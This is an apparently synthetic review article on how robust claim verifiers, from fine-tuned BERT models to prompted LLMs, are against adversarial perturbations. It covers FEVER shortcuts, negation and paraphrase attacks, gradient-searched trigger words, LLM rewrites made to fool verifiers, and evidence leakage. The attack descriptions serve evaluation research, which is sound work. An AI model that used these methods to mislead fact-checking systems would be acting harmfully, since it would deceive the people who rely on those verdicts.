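# Robustness of large language model fact-checkers to the perturbations that broke fine-tuned claim verifiers

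## What did fine-tuned claim verifiers learn, and what broke them?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true, usually by comparing it with written sources. The software's claim verifier takes a claim, usually with some evidence, and returns a verdict. From 2018 to about 2021, researchers built most verifiers by training a neural network on many thousands of claims that people had already labelled with verdicts. These fine-tuned verifiers typically started from BERT or RoBERTa, language models that had learned general English from large amounts of text. They did well on claims that resembled their training data, but much worse when researchers made small, controlled changes to the claims, such as adding a "not", rewording the sentence or replacing a date with a small calculation. Researchers call these changes perturbations, and a verifier is robust if its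 verdicts stay correct under them.

Much fact-checking software now relies on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models receive an instruction to check a claim but no training specific to that task. How much they share the weaknesses of the older verifiers depends partly on what caused those weaknesses.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) includes the example claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. A verifier that works from Wikipedia first searches for pages that share words with the claim and finds the page on *Bullitt*. It then picks the sentences on that page closest to the claim, one of which names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer. A classifier compares the claim with that sentence and returns Supported, Refuted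 or Not Enough Information. The right answer is Refuted. If the search had found only a sentence about the film's stunts, the right answer would have been Not Enough Information.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) adds two stages to this pipeline, picking out claims worth checking at the start and writing a justification for the verdict at the end. Most robustness tests concern the search and the verdict. Since a wrong answer can come from either, researchers often skip the search and give the classifier gold evidence, the passages that human annotators marked as deciding the claim.

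Most of this work uses FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). An annotator read one sentence from Wikipedia, wrote a claim containing a single fact, and then wrote altered versions of the claim by paraphrasing it, negating it, swapping one name or relation for another, or making it more general or more specific. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence then gave each claim one of three labels and recorded the sentences they based it on.

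The guidelines allowed about a minute for writing each altered claim, and most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by inserting "not". Thorne and colleagues noticed this during trials and redesigned the interface to discourage it. Their first complete system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87% when it also had to return the right evidence. This stricter measure became known as the FEVER score. Search was the weaker part of the system. In 58% of a sample of its errors, it had found no correct evidence.

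### Verdicts without evidence

Later verifiers quickly raised these numbers, and Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, asked how much of the gain came from reading evidence. They trained BERT on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy. Guessing among the three equally common labels would have given 33.3%, while NSMN, the best system from the first FEVER competition, scored 69.7% on the same claims with evidence.

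To find out what the claim-only model was using, Schuster and colleagues looked for word pairs that went with a particular label. They ranked each phrase *w* for each label *l* by local mutual information:

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) · log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

The first factor favours phrases that often occur with the label. The second is large when the label is much more common among claims with the phrase than among claims in general. For Refuted, the top-ranked phrases were almost all negations: "did not", "yet to", "refused to", "failed to". About one in five training claims is labelled Refuted, but 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in Refuted claims. In the development claims the figure is 90%, so learning the cue also helped a verifier on claims it had not seen. Such a cue is a shortcut, because it correlates with the right verdict in the dataset without being a reason for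 it.

A rival explanation is that the model already knew some of the facts. Schuster and colleagues tested this by giving an older, simpler network either word representations learned from a large body of text or random ones. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so stored knowledge accounted for little of the score. That argument is weaker for BERT, whose training text included Wikipedia. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that evidence raised RoBERTa's score from 61.50% on claims alone to 88.93%, but the claim-only score was 79.09% once the claims labelled Not Enough Information were removed.

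Schuster and colleagues then built a test on which the cue could not help. They started from a FEVER pair, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a passage describing him as English. They wrote a second pair by hand with the same relation but a contrary fact, in this case the claim that he is an American actor and a passage describing him as American. Crossing the two pairs gives four combinations, in which each claim is Supported by one passage and Refuted by the other. Every phrase in a claim therefore occurs equally often with both verdicts, and a verifier that ignores the evidence can do no better than chance. The symmetric test set has 956 pairs built from 239 originals. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended verdict in 94% of cases, so faulty labels cannot explain much of what followed.

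| Verifier | FEVER development claims | Symmetric pairs | Symmetric pairs after re-weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | not tested |
| ESIM (an earlier neural network) | 80.8% | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 61.6% |

With two labels, chance accuracy is 50%. The last column shows a repair that Schuster and colleagues tried, which gave more weight in training to claims that contain a give-away phrase but don't carry the label it usually signals. It raised accuracy on the symmetric set by about three points but lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims by 1.6 points. Other repairs did somewhat better but didn't close the gap. The best method compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reached 66.25% on the symmetric set, against 55.13% for an unmodified BERT.

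### Four families of attack

The symmetric set removes a cue. Other researchers instead altered claims until verifiers failed. They tested networks such as ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa, but no prompted language models.

Negation is the clearest case. Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules that matched common claim patterns in FEVER and turned each match into new claims. One rule turns the *Bullitt* claim into "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", which changes the correct verdict from Refuted to Supported. With gold evidence, a standard classifier of the time fell from 89.03% to 56.97% on claims negated this simply. On more elaborate negations, such as a statement that there is a film a certain person did not direct, it fell from 88.50% to 48.85%. Thorne and Vlachos suspected that the models relied on word overlap between claim and evidence, which a "not" barely changes. The cue that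 Schuster and colleagues found may also have contributed. It would help when negation makes a true claim false and hurt when negation makes a false claim true, and the figures combine both cases.

Rewording a claim without changing its meaning does not change the correct verdict. "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" is false, as was the original claim. On claims of this kind, the same classifier dropped from 88.69% to 76.80%, a smaller loss than negation caused. Athene, one of the leading complete systems, fell further, from 68.60% to 40.32%, mostly because it labelled nearly all the reworded claims Supported. Across all their rules and systems, Thorne and Vlachos measured losses of between 11 and 29 percentage points. Some of this is noise, since 30 of the 300 new claims they inspected by hand were ungrammatical or otherwise unusable, but one bad claim in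 ten cannot account for losses of that size.

A harder kind of change makes the claim depend on several facts or on a calculation with dates. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty et al., 2020) took the claim that *The Nice Guys* is a 2016 action comedy and added that its director is a Danish screenwriter known for *Lethal Weapon*. To check this multi-hop claim, a verifier must identify the film's director and read that person's page as well. For dates, the paper replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005" or "in the first decade of the 21st century". It scored attacks by potency, the average share of claims on which the competing systems failed, either by giving the wrong verdict or by missing the evidence. Potency was 88% for multi-hop claims whose correct verdict was Supported and 93% for those whose correct verdict was Refuted. For altered dates, it was 59% and 80%.

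For comparison with those percentages, unaltered FEVER claims already had a potency of 45% in a trial by Thorne and Vlachos with a similar set of systems, because search failed so often. Hidey and colleagues had found earlier that their own model retrieved all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence, 17% of those that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more. Many failures on multi-hop claims therefore came from search, but not all of them. When Hidey and colleagues improved search on multi-hop claims, the share of correct verdicts fell from 55.81% to 33.72%, which they took as a hint that the classifier was learning which labels were likely instead of how claim and evidence relate.

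The most mechanical attack added trigger words to claims. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) used a RoBERTa verifier's gradients (the signals that steer its training) to search for single words that would push it towards a chosen wrong label when placed in front of any claim. The verifier's average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from .866 to .602. For words meant to turn Supported into Refuted, it fell from .938 to .060. But many of the strongest triggers were words like "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". A true claim may no longer be true with "nobody" in front of it, in which case Refuted is the correct label. When the researchers also made the search keep the claim's meaning close to the original, the average score was .763, which is well over half of the way back to .866. How to count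 such cases is part of the wider problem of defining a fair attack.

### From training to prompting

A prompted verifier is a general language model given a prompt that contains the claim, usually some evidence, and a request for a verdict. It has not been trained on labelled claims for this task. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) describes the move from hand-written rules to deep learning and then to such models, and gives their tendency to make up facts as one reason developers added search.

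A retrieval-augmented verifier searches a collection or the web for evidence before it gives a verdict. The FEVER systems also searched for evidence, but the newer verifiers pair the search with a general model. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) describes an entry to a competition for such systems. Entries had to check real-world claims against web documents in under a minute per claim, using only openly available language models. As with the FEVER score, a correct verdict earned credit only if its evidence was good enough.

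There are good reasons to expect the old shortcuts to disappear in prompted models. The association between "did not" and Refuted came from how FEVER's annotators wrote false claims, and BERT learned it from thousands of labelled examples. A prompted model is not fine-tuned on those examples. Its pretraining data also contains far more ways of wording a fact than 65 templates can produce, and modern search may find the second page needed to verify a multi-hop claim.

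The opposite expectation is also reasonable. FEVER has been public since 2018, and a model trained on much of the web may have seen its claims together with their verdicts. Developers also train language models to follow instructions, often on collections of public datasets, and FEVER is not the only dataset with give-away phrases. Schuster and colleagues point to SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for testing inference, where one sentence of a pair is often enough to guess the label. A prompt with a few worked examples can also reintroduce negation as a cue if every refuted example contains a "not". Reliance on word overlap need not come from FEVER either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark on which minor edits still misled prompted models, including Llama 3 and Mistral.

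Large models also store a great deal of knowledge, which changes what the older tests measure. A model may have learned in training who directed *Bullitt*, so a high claim-only score is no longer good evidence of a shortcut. A model may also answer from stored knowledge instead of the passage. Half of the passages in the symmetric set state invented facts. Given the passage in which Tim Roth is American, a model that relies on stored knowledge will label the claim that he is English Supported, and the test will count that as an error.

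## What counts as a fair test of robustness?

A robustness test edits a claim or its evidence and compares the verifier's new verdict with the correct one. Label-preserving perturbations, such as the rewording of the *Bullitt* claim, don't change the correct verdict, so a verifier fails if its verdict changes. Label-flipping perturbations, such as adding a "not" to that claim, reverse the correct verdict, so a verifier fails if it keeps its old one.

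A fair assessment needs both tests that preserve a claim's label and tests that change it, because a verifier can pass either kind for a bad reason. A verifier that looked only at the names in a claim would pass most rewordings, which preserve the label. One that reversed its answer at every "not" would do well on simple negations, which change the label, and only a label-preserving test, such as a double negation, would expose it.

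### Two measures called attack success rate

Researchers often summarise a label-preserving test by its attack success rate, the share of perturbed claims that make the verifier err. There are at least two ways to compute it. The first looks only at claims that the verifier judged correctly before the edit:

rate of broken verdicts = (verdicts that went from right to wrong) / (verdicts that were right before)

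The second is the relative fall in accuracy:

relative fall = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Suppose a verifier judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and an edit turns 10 of its right verdicts wrong and 10 of its wrong verdicts right. The first measure gives 10/80, or 12.5%. The second gives 0%, because accuracy is 80% both before and after the edit. The two agree only when the edit corrects no wrong verdicts.

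The first measure suits someone worried about attackers, who can choose which claims to reword, while the second suits someone who checks claims in bulk and wants to know whether errors will become more common. But the first also counts noise, because prompted models often pick their words partly at random and may give two different verdicts on the same unedited claim. Ten changes in each direction could be entirely noise, and running the model twice on the unedited claims would show how much of the rate is. The first measure also ignores claims that the verifier got wrong before the edits, so a verifier that judges only 20 claims in 100 correctly has an attack success rate of zero if it keeps all 20 of those verdicts.

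Liu and colleagues found no shared set of models, measures or limits on how far an edit may go. *FACTEVAL* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) tests verifiers with small edits to claims. Its percentages are therefore comparable with those from another paper only if both papers use the same formula.

### When the edit changes the fact

Both measures assume that the tester knows the correct verdict after the edit, which was already in doubt for trigger words such as "nobody". In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) accounted for the correctness of the altered claims when scoring attacks and systems, and noted that other evaluations often ignored it.

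Language models have made the problem worse. A model that rewrites whole sentences can change a date or drop a condition without making the grammar awkward. It can also easily appear to fool a verifier by making the false claim true. People have caught such cases in work on persuasive rewrites, but checking thousands of claims by hand is slow. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the check.

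GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Mistral-7B each rewrote 400 Refuted claims from FEVER in five styles, producing 4,000 rewrites. One claim was that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. When told to leave out details, GPT-4.1 rewrote it as "Danger UXB is a television series". The verifier changed its verdict, which conventional scoring counts as a successful attack, but the new claim is true.

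AtomEval first splits the original claim and its rewrite into atoms, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers. The modifiers hold whatever else the truth of the statement depends on, such as a date, a place, a quantity, a negation or a word like "only". In the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film from 2010, the year is a modifier. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tests whether each original atom still follows from the rewrite. Separate rules compare dates, quantities and words like "only". The rewrite is valid only if every original atom survives. With *H* = 1 for a valid rewrite and 0 for an invalid one, the validity-aware rate over the *N* claims that the verifier first judged correctly is:

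VASR = (1/*N*) · Σ [new verdict is wrong] · *H*

Without *H*, this is the rate of broken verdicts.

AtomEval lets a rewrite add material as long as the original atoms remain. This works for false claims, which stay false whatever is added, but it would not work for true ones, because an unsupported addition can change the correct verdict from Supported to Not Enough Information. The check can also be stricter than label preservation requires. AtomEval rejects "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture", which is still false, because it no longer mentions a desk.

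Two experts judged 400 of the rewrites by hand, and AtomEval agreed with their final labels on 87.5%. Its precision and recall imply that 40 of its 50 errors were invalid rewrites that it accepted, so the corrected rates are probably still too high. Agreement fell to 69.5% when AtomEval did not split the claims into atoms.

The table shows the success rates before and after the check, in percent, calculated from the counts that Cen and colleagues report. Both verifiers, one built on BERT and one on the newer Gemma-7B, were fine-tuned on FEVER and received fixed evidence. The figures therefore concern the quality of the attacks and provide little evidence about prompted verifiers.

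| Style of rewrite | Mistral-7B against BERT | GPT-4.1 against BERT | Mistral-7B against Gemma | GPT-4.1 against Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several facts or dates at once | 90.0 → 15.1 | 57.1 → 51.7 | 68.3 → 8.8 | 8.0 → 7.5 |
| Facts mixed from different contexts | 58.6 → 14.2 | 31.1 → 13.3 | 37.1 → 4.3 | 16.5 → 8.3 |
| Details left out | 49.8 → 0.0 | 25.1 → 1.5 | 78.4 → 0.3 | 41.1 → 2.1 |
| Unsupported detail added | 39.0 → 12.7 | 11.2 → 11.2 | 41.9 → 6.7 | 2.9 → 2.9 |
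| Conversational rewording | 25.7 → 9.7 | 12.7 → 10.3 | 40.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 2.4 |
| All styles | 52.6 → 10.3 | 27.4 → 17.6 | 53.2 → 5.0 | 17.1 → 4.6 |

Only 642 of the 2,644 apparent successes passed the validity check. Leaving out details had the highest raw success rate against Gemma with either rewriter, but it came last in every column once invalid rewrites were removed. Mistral-7B had a higher raw success rate than GPT-4.1 in all ten comparisons, but GPT-4.1 produced more valid successes against BERT, 291 to 171. Most of those came from the style that combines several facts. Against Gemma the two were almost level, with 93 valid successes for Mistral-7B and 87 for GPT-4.1.

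Sentence similarity, a common substitute for checking validity, would not have revealed this. When GPT-4.1 left out details, its successful rewrites against BERT had an average similarity to the originals of 0.840, but 78 of the 83 were invalid. The successful rewrites that combined several facts had a lower average, 0.803, but 171 of the 189 were valid.

Some of AtomEval's decisions are open to dispute. It accepted a rewrite in which insider reports indicated that *Reign Over Me* was a 2010 production. The evidence shows that the film dates from 2007, but not what insiders reported. A careful verifier might well answer Not Enough Information, which AtomEval counts as an error.

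### Facts the model already knows

Even a valid edit can give a misleading result if the model has memorized the answer from Wikipedia or the benchmark itself. Such a model may judge every rewording correctly without using the passage, and so look more robust than it is. Conversely, if an edit hides the name that the model needed to recall the fact, accuracy will fall, and the fall will look like sensitivity to wording.

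Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to measure this on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence from the web. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to judge 2,554 claims as true or false without evidence, then repeated the test with names, dates and similar details replaced by placeholders. Accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims the model judged correctly dropped from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share for false claims rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. Most of the claims are false, so the two changes nearly cancelled out. With the placeholders, the model was no more accurate than if it had called every claim false.

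Hiding names also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. To separate the two effects, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an older model whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. With names hidden, its recognition of true claims rose from 39.4% to 68.6%. They concluded that most of Qwen's drop came from memorised outcomes. But GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because its accuracy on the original claims was 60.6%, below the score for always answering "false". The placeholders also turned some claims into nonsense. In one, software labelled COVID-19 as a person, so the masked claim described a vaccine to fight a person.

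A further comparison supports their conclusion better. Masking lowered Qwen's confidence that a claim was true by 0.279 on true claims and by 0.089 on false ones. Phi-4, another recent model, showed a similar gap. If masking had only made the models less confident in claims generally, the two drops should have been about equal. The test does not show whether the models learned the outcomes from news reports or from the dataset, but either way they had information from outside the evidence.

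The simplest control is to run the same verifier on the claims alone and report how much the evidence improves its performance. Another is to test on invented facts, like those in the symmetric test set, which a model cannot have memorised. Testing on claims newer than the model's training text prevents memorisation more directly, but some of those claims will no longer be new for later models. Lu and Setiawan knew of no dataset that combines such claims with dated evidence.

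### Evidence published after the claim

Testing verifiers that search the web raises a second problem, which newer claims do not solve. Many test claims come from fact-checking organisations, so a search may return the article that gives the verdict, and the verifier then only has to copy the verdict. Lu and Setiawan cite earlier work which found that the evidence supplied in datasets such as MultiFC often came from the same article as the label.

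Whether it is fair for a model to use old fact-checks depends on the purpose of the test. Misleading claims often recur, and *Attacks by Content* (2025) describes old fact-checks as highly effective in practice, even though researchers regard using them as "cheating". A test of a finished product could reasonably allow them, but a test of whether a model can weigh evidence should not, because a new claim has no fact-check to find.

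Even after fact-checking sites are removed from the results, other pages written after the claim can contain the answer. Lu and Setiawan removed those sites and then estimated when each remaining piece of AVeriTeC evidence first appeared. Qwen3-14B judged 84.4% of claims correctly with all of this evidence and 78.2% with only what they could date to before the claim. This 6.2-point gap overstates the benefit of later evidence, because they found no earlier evidence for 54% of the claims. The gap was 3.1 points for the other claims, and some of that may come from excluding older pages that they could not date. The gap was close to zero on a second dataset, QuanTemp++, where only 4.1% of the evidence was newer than the claim.

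For live searches, researchers often rely on a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using 393 forecasting questions with known answers. They limited Google to pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some pages had been updated since publication. Others included links to newer stories, such as a 2016 article that appeared beside a snippet about a missile launch in December 2023. The percentages are approximate because a language model scored the pages, and it matched human ratings exactly in 76% of a sample. The results also come from forecasting, but researchers use the same filters when they test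 fact-checkers.

El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of the web, though they did not test them. A second filter on the content of the search results can also help. *OracleProto* (2026), another framework for testing forecasts, reports an audit of 10,000 results that had passed such a filter, of which 137 (1.37%) contained a fact from after the cutoff. Even a rate that low can matter if a verifier reads dozens of results for each claim.

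A strict cutoff may leave the verifier with nothing to read. On the 1,361 AVeriTeC claims without datable earlier evidence, Qwen3-14B still gave the expected verdict 74.6% of the time. It can only have done so through stored knowledge, cues in the claims or guessing. Not Enough Information would have been a sensible answer to many of these claims, but the prompt allowed only Supported or Refuted.

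## Do misspellings, rewordings and appended phrases still change the verdict?

A misspelled name, a synonym or a more casual tone should not change a claim's verdict, but it often did with the older verifiers, even with gold evidence. Mamta and Cocarascu built FactEval to test whether prompted verifiers have the same problem. It makes small edits to 9,999 FEVER test claims, split evenly among the three labels, and keeps the evidence fixed.

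The tests covered three open models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters and were small even for 2025. Mistral and Gemma had been trained to follow instructions, while Llama was the base version, trained only to continue text. The zero-shot prompts contained only instructions, the few-shot prompts added two worked examples for each label, and the chain-of-thought prompts asked the model to think step by step. The comparison was a BERT verifier fine-tuned on FEVER.

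FactEval has 17 kinds of edit, although the paper counts 16. Some are ordinary variations in writing, such as "didn't" for "did not", a number written out as a word, an adjective replaced by a synonym, or a verb that disagrees with its subject. Others imitate typing errors by swapping, repeating, adding or dropping letters. The phonetic edits use spellings people have invented online, such as "wasss". The harshest edits replace characters with lookalikes from other alphabets ("Aññie") or with digits, as in leetspeak ("M3xican"). One edit shuffles the words of the claim, and another adds "and true is true" three times at the end.

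The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the edits. When FactEval applies an edit at two strengths, the row shows accuracy under the stronger one, which alters half of the words or characters.

| Edit | Llama zero-shot | Llama few-shot | Mistral zero-shot | Mistral few-shot | Mistral chain-of-thought | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 66.6 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 94.0 |
| Contractions | 47.6 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 81.4 |
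| Synonyms | 46.8 | 63.2 | 69.7 | 81.2 | 75.1 | 81.4 |
| Typing errors | 44.2 | 59.0 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 75.0 |
| Phonetic spellings | 39.6 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 78.0 | 74.2 | 64.0 |
| Swapped letters | 39.1 | 47.6 | 65.7 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| "and true is true" | 44.7 | 41.2 | 66.5 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 80.3 |
| Shuffled words | 35.7 | 48.7 | 60.3 | 59.9 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Lookalike characters | 47.5 | 51.2 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 65.3 | 70.9 |
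| Digits for letters | 37.5 | 38.2 | 46.6 | 43.0 | 42.7 | 48.7 |

Mamta and Cocarascu also report attack success rates. For zero-shot Mistral, these are 2.9% for contractions, 3.8% for synonyms and 35.9% for the heavy use of digits. They describe the rate as the share of edited claims that successfully attack the model, but most of their figures are within a point or two of the relative fall in accuracy. With digits, accuracy falls from 72.73% to 46.58%, a relative fall of 36.0%. The share of verdicts that changed could therefore be much higher than these rates.

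### A loss the edits don't explain

Six light edits (contractions, expansions, numbers written as words, synonyms, repeated words and wrong verb agreement) each lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.0% to between 81.2% and 81.8%. Such similar drops would be a strange coincidence, because the edits have little to do with each other and affect different claims. Many FEVER claims contain no number, for example, and many contain nothing to contract.

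A more likely explanation is that the edited claims share some other difference from the originals, such as a formatting change introduced during processing. This is an inference that only the code used to produce the claims could confirm. Among the paper's examples, one edited claim has a stray space before its full stop, and several with swapped letters have also lost their capitals. Stray spaces alone are unlikely to be the cause, because BERT's standard software separates punctuation from words anyway.

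The prompted models show a similar pattern. Zero-shot Llama lost about ten points on each of the lightest edits. It scored lower with "didn't" in place of "did not" (47.6%) than with a quarter of the characters replaced by lookalikes (49.8%), although the contraction can't plausibly be harder to read.

One result counts against the formatting explanation. Mamta and Cocarascu retrained BERT on both original claims and claims with the heavier edits. It then scored about 93% on unaltered claims but still only 72% to 79% on edited ones. If formatting were the whole problem, retraining should have taught BERT to handle it, provided the same software prepared the training claims.

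Accuracy on lightly edited claims is a better baseline for the harsher edits than accuracy on the originals. With contractions as the baseline, heavy phonetic misspelling lowered BERT's accuracy by 17 points, but Mistral's by only 4 with worked examples and 5 without. Ordinary typing errors lowered BERT's accuracy by about 6 points and Mistral's by between 3 and 4. Prompted Mistral seems to cope with misspelling better than the fine-tuned verifier, which had probably seen few misspelled claims in training. Swapped letters are a partial exception, since they lowered few-shot Llama's accuracy by nearly 16 points.

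### When noise destroys the claim

Shuffling the words of a claim lowered few-shot Mistral's score by 24 points, but many of the verdicts counted as errors may be correct for the shuffled claim. Shuffling can turn "Rome is larger than Oslo" into "Oslo is larger than Rome", which has a different correct verdict. Synonyms can cause the same problem. One of the paper's examples replaces "good" with "nice" in the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard*, so the claim no longer names the film.

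When character substitution targets half of a claim's characters, readers may also be unable to tell which person or place the claim is about. Mamta and Cocarascu do not report testing whether people could still read the claims. Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that an attack should preserve a claim's fluency and its label, so that a failure reveals faulty reasoning instead of sensitivity to noise. By that standard, the largest losses in FactEval are the weakest evidence about reasoning. They still matter to a platform that has to check posts from people who disguise their spelling.

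All three models changed their verdicts on the four lookalike examples printed in the paper whose correct label is Supported or Refuted, and 10 of the 12 new verdicts were Not Enough Information. For the claim that Benjamin Franklin was born in 1790, with his name in lookalike letters, all three moved from Refuted to Not Enough Information. With swapped letters, only 5 of 10 such changes were to Not Enough Information. Llama changed its verdict on "LinkedIn is based in Russia" to Supported when the letters were scrambled.

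These examples are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often this happens, but the scores suggest a similar pattern. With half of the characters eligible for replacement by digits, few-shot Llama had an accuracy of 38.2% and an average F1 score of 26.6%. A model that gave every claim the same verdict would score 33.3% and 16.7%, so Llama was evidently giving the same verdict to most claims. If that verdict was Not Enough Information, the behaviour is partly defensible, because evidence about Benjamin Franklin does not settle a claim about an unrecognisable name. It would also be a less harmful mistake for a fact-checking service than calling a false claim true.

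### Showing the model edited examples

A prompted model has no training set where developers could add noisy claims, but they can put such claims in the prompt. Mamta and Cocarascu tried this with Mistral, giving it six original examples and six edited ones. By their measure, the attack success rate fell in 6 of 20 tests and rose in the other 14. The biggest improvements came on the harshest edits, with the rate falling from 38.3% to 23.4% for the lighter use of digits and from 28.6% to 17.7% for shuffled words. For inserted letters it rose from 6.2% to 11.4%, an increase they attribute to the noise added to the prompt.

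Their measure is misleading here, however, because it compares accuracy under the new prompts with the 83.8% that Mistral scored on unaltered claims under the old one. With the new prompts, Mistral usually scored 85% to 88% on unaltered claims. Measured from these baselines, the loss on lightly applied lookalike characters rises from 9.1% to 11.3%, so that improvement disappears. The improvement on digits remains, with a loss of 25.9% instead of 38.3%. Some of the increase in general accuracy may also come from using twelve examples instead of six, and testing a prompt with twelve unedited examples would have shown how much.

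Retraining BERT on edited claims worked better against heavy use of digits. Its loss fell from 48.2% to 17.1%, while its accuracy on unaltered claims dropped by only one point. Retraining made no difference for swapped letters.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised Mistral's accuracy on unaltered claims from 72.7% to 81.1% but did not make it more robust to edits. Contractions reduced its accuracy by 6.3% in relative terms with chain-of-thought prompting and by 2.9% without it. With chain-of-thought prompting, Mistral still judged more of the lightly edited claims correctly than with zero-shot prompting, but fewer of those with shuffled words or digits.

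### Conflicting figures for Gemma, and the subgroups

The table omits Gemma because its reported figures contradict each other. With worked examples, its reported accuracy on unaltered claims is 61.3%. But for each of the first nine edits, the reported accuracy and attack success rate imply a starting accuracy of about 53%. If 61.3% is right, contractions reduce Gemma's accuracy by 19% in relative terms, compared with the reported 7.1%.

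The main results also conflict with Mamta and Cocarascu's subgroup analysis, which breaks down accuracy on unaltered claims by subject. Averaging the groups with and without a date, weighted by size, gives 59.9% for zero-shot Gemma and 77.4% for few-shot Gemma, whereas the main results give 77.4% for zero-shot and 61.3% for few-shot. One of the two probably has the zero-shot and few-shot labels swapped. It is therefore unclear whether worked examples raised Gemma's accuracy by about 16 points or lowered it by as much, and the same uncertainty affects any comparison with its chain-of-thought score of 72.1%.

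Mamta and Cocarascu conclude from their subgroup analysis that the models do not treat demographic groups equally. The most striking result is zero-shot Llama's 36.6% accuracy on claims about Mexicans, against 57.4% overall. However, that group has only 41 claims, and few-shot Mistral scored 85.4% on them, slightly above its average. The groups for Spanish people and Chinese nationals are even smaller, with 32 and 35 claims. Among the larger groups, zero-shot Llama scored 58.1% on claims about men and 57.0% on claims about women. The proportion of true claims may also differ between groups, which could produce gaps in accuracy without any demographic bias.

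Zero-shot Mistral did better on positively worded claims (75.6%) than on negatively worded ones (66.2%), but Gemma with chain-of-thought prompting did slightly worse on the positive ones. The sizes listed for the three sentiment groups (1,824, 4,614 and 2,733) are the same as those for claims naming places, people and organisations, so at least one set is presumably a copying error. Claims with dates were harder for Llama and Mistral in every setting.

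### Rewording the claim

Paraphrase is a fairer test than scrambled spelling, since a good paraphrase is as readable as the original. Claims are also paraphrased in practice, when people repeat a rumour in their own words or use a language model to polish their writing. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how 11 open models of between 2 and 38 billion parameters handle claims rewritten by a language model. Each model had to decide whether a table or figure from a scientific paper supported a claim. To create the refuted cases, the researchers altered the table or figure and left the claim unchanged, so the original claim's wording could not reveal the verdict.

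A language model rewrote the claims in five ways: to correct the grammar, improve the flow, match the style of a conference, impress reviewers or sound more cautious. In a separate test, it only inserted one word that language models tend to overuse, either a decorative word such as "noteworthy" or a cautious one such as "approximately".

Most models showed no significant loss of accuracy. Among the larger ones, Qwen3-VL-32B had the clearest loss, with its F1 score falling from 0.805 to 0.771 on claims rewritten to impress reviewers. Gemma 4 31B fell from 0.824 to 0.798 on the same claims. Cautious rewriting raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 0.710 to 0.745.

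Although the verdicts were stable, the models' confidence changed. Wu and colleagues ran each case ten times and recorded how often the model answered that the evidence supported the claim. Cautious wording raised that share for all 11 models, on both supported and refuted claims. On refuted claims, the increase ranged from 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Inserting a single cautious word raised the share by 1.4 to 3.7 points. Correcting the grammar or improving the flow had little effect.

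Some of this movement is reasonable, because a claim that "approximately 46.6%" of participants finished only primary school is easier to satisfy than one that gives exactly 46.6%. A careful human would also be slightly more willing to accept it. Four researchers compared 282 rewrites with the originals and judged that 81.8% had kept the meaning. The figure was lowest, at 74.5%, for rewrites meant to impress reviewers, which also caused the largest losses of accuracy in the two bigger models, so those losses may come partly from changed claims. The upward shift still matters for a verifier that uses a confidence threshold, because hedged wording could push a false claim above it.

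The newer models clearly handle paraphrase better than the classifier tested by Thorne and Vlachos, which lost about 12 points under simple rule-based rewording even with gold evidence, though the materials differ too much for an exact comparison. The evidence on informal wording is less direct. In the test by Cen and colleagues, GPT-4.1's conversational rewrites fooled BERT more often than they fooled Gemma-7B, even after the validity check. Both were fine-tuned verifiers, so the gap suggests that the larger underlying model helps, but it does not show how a prompted model would behave.

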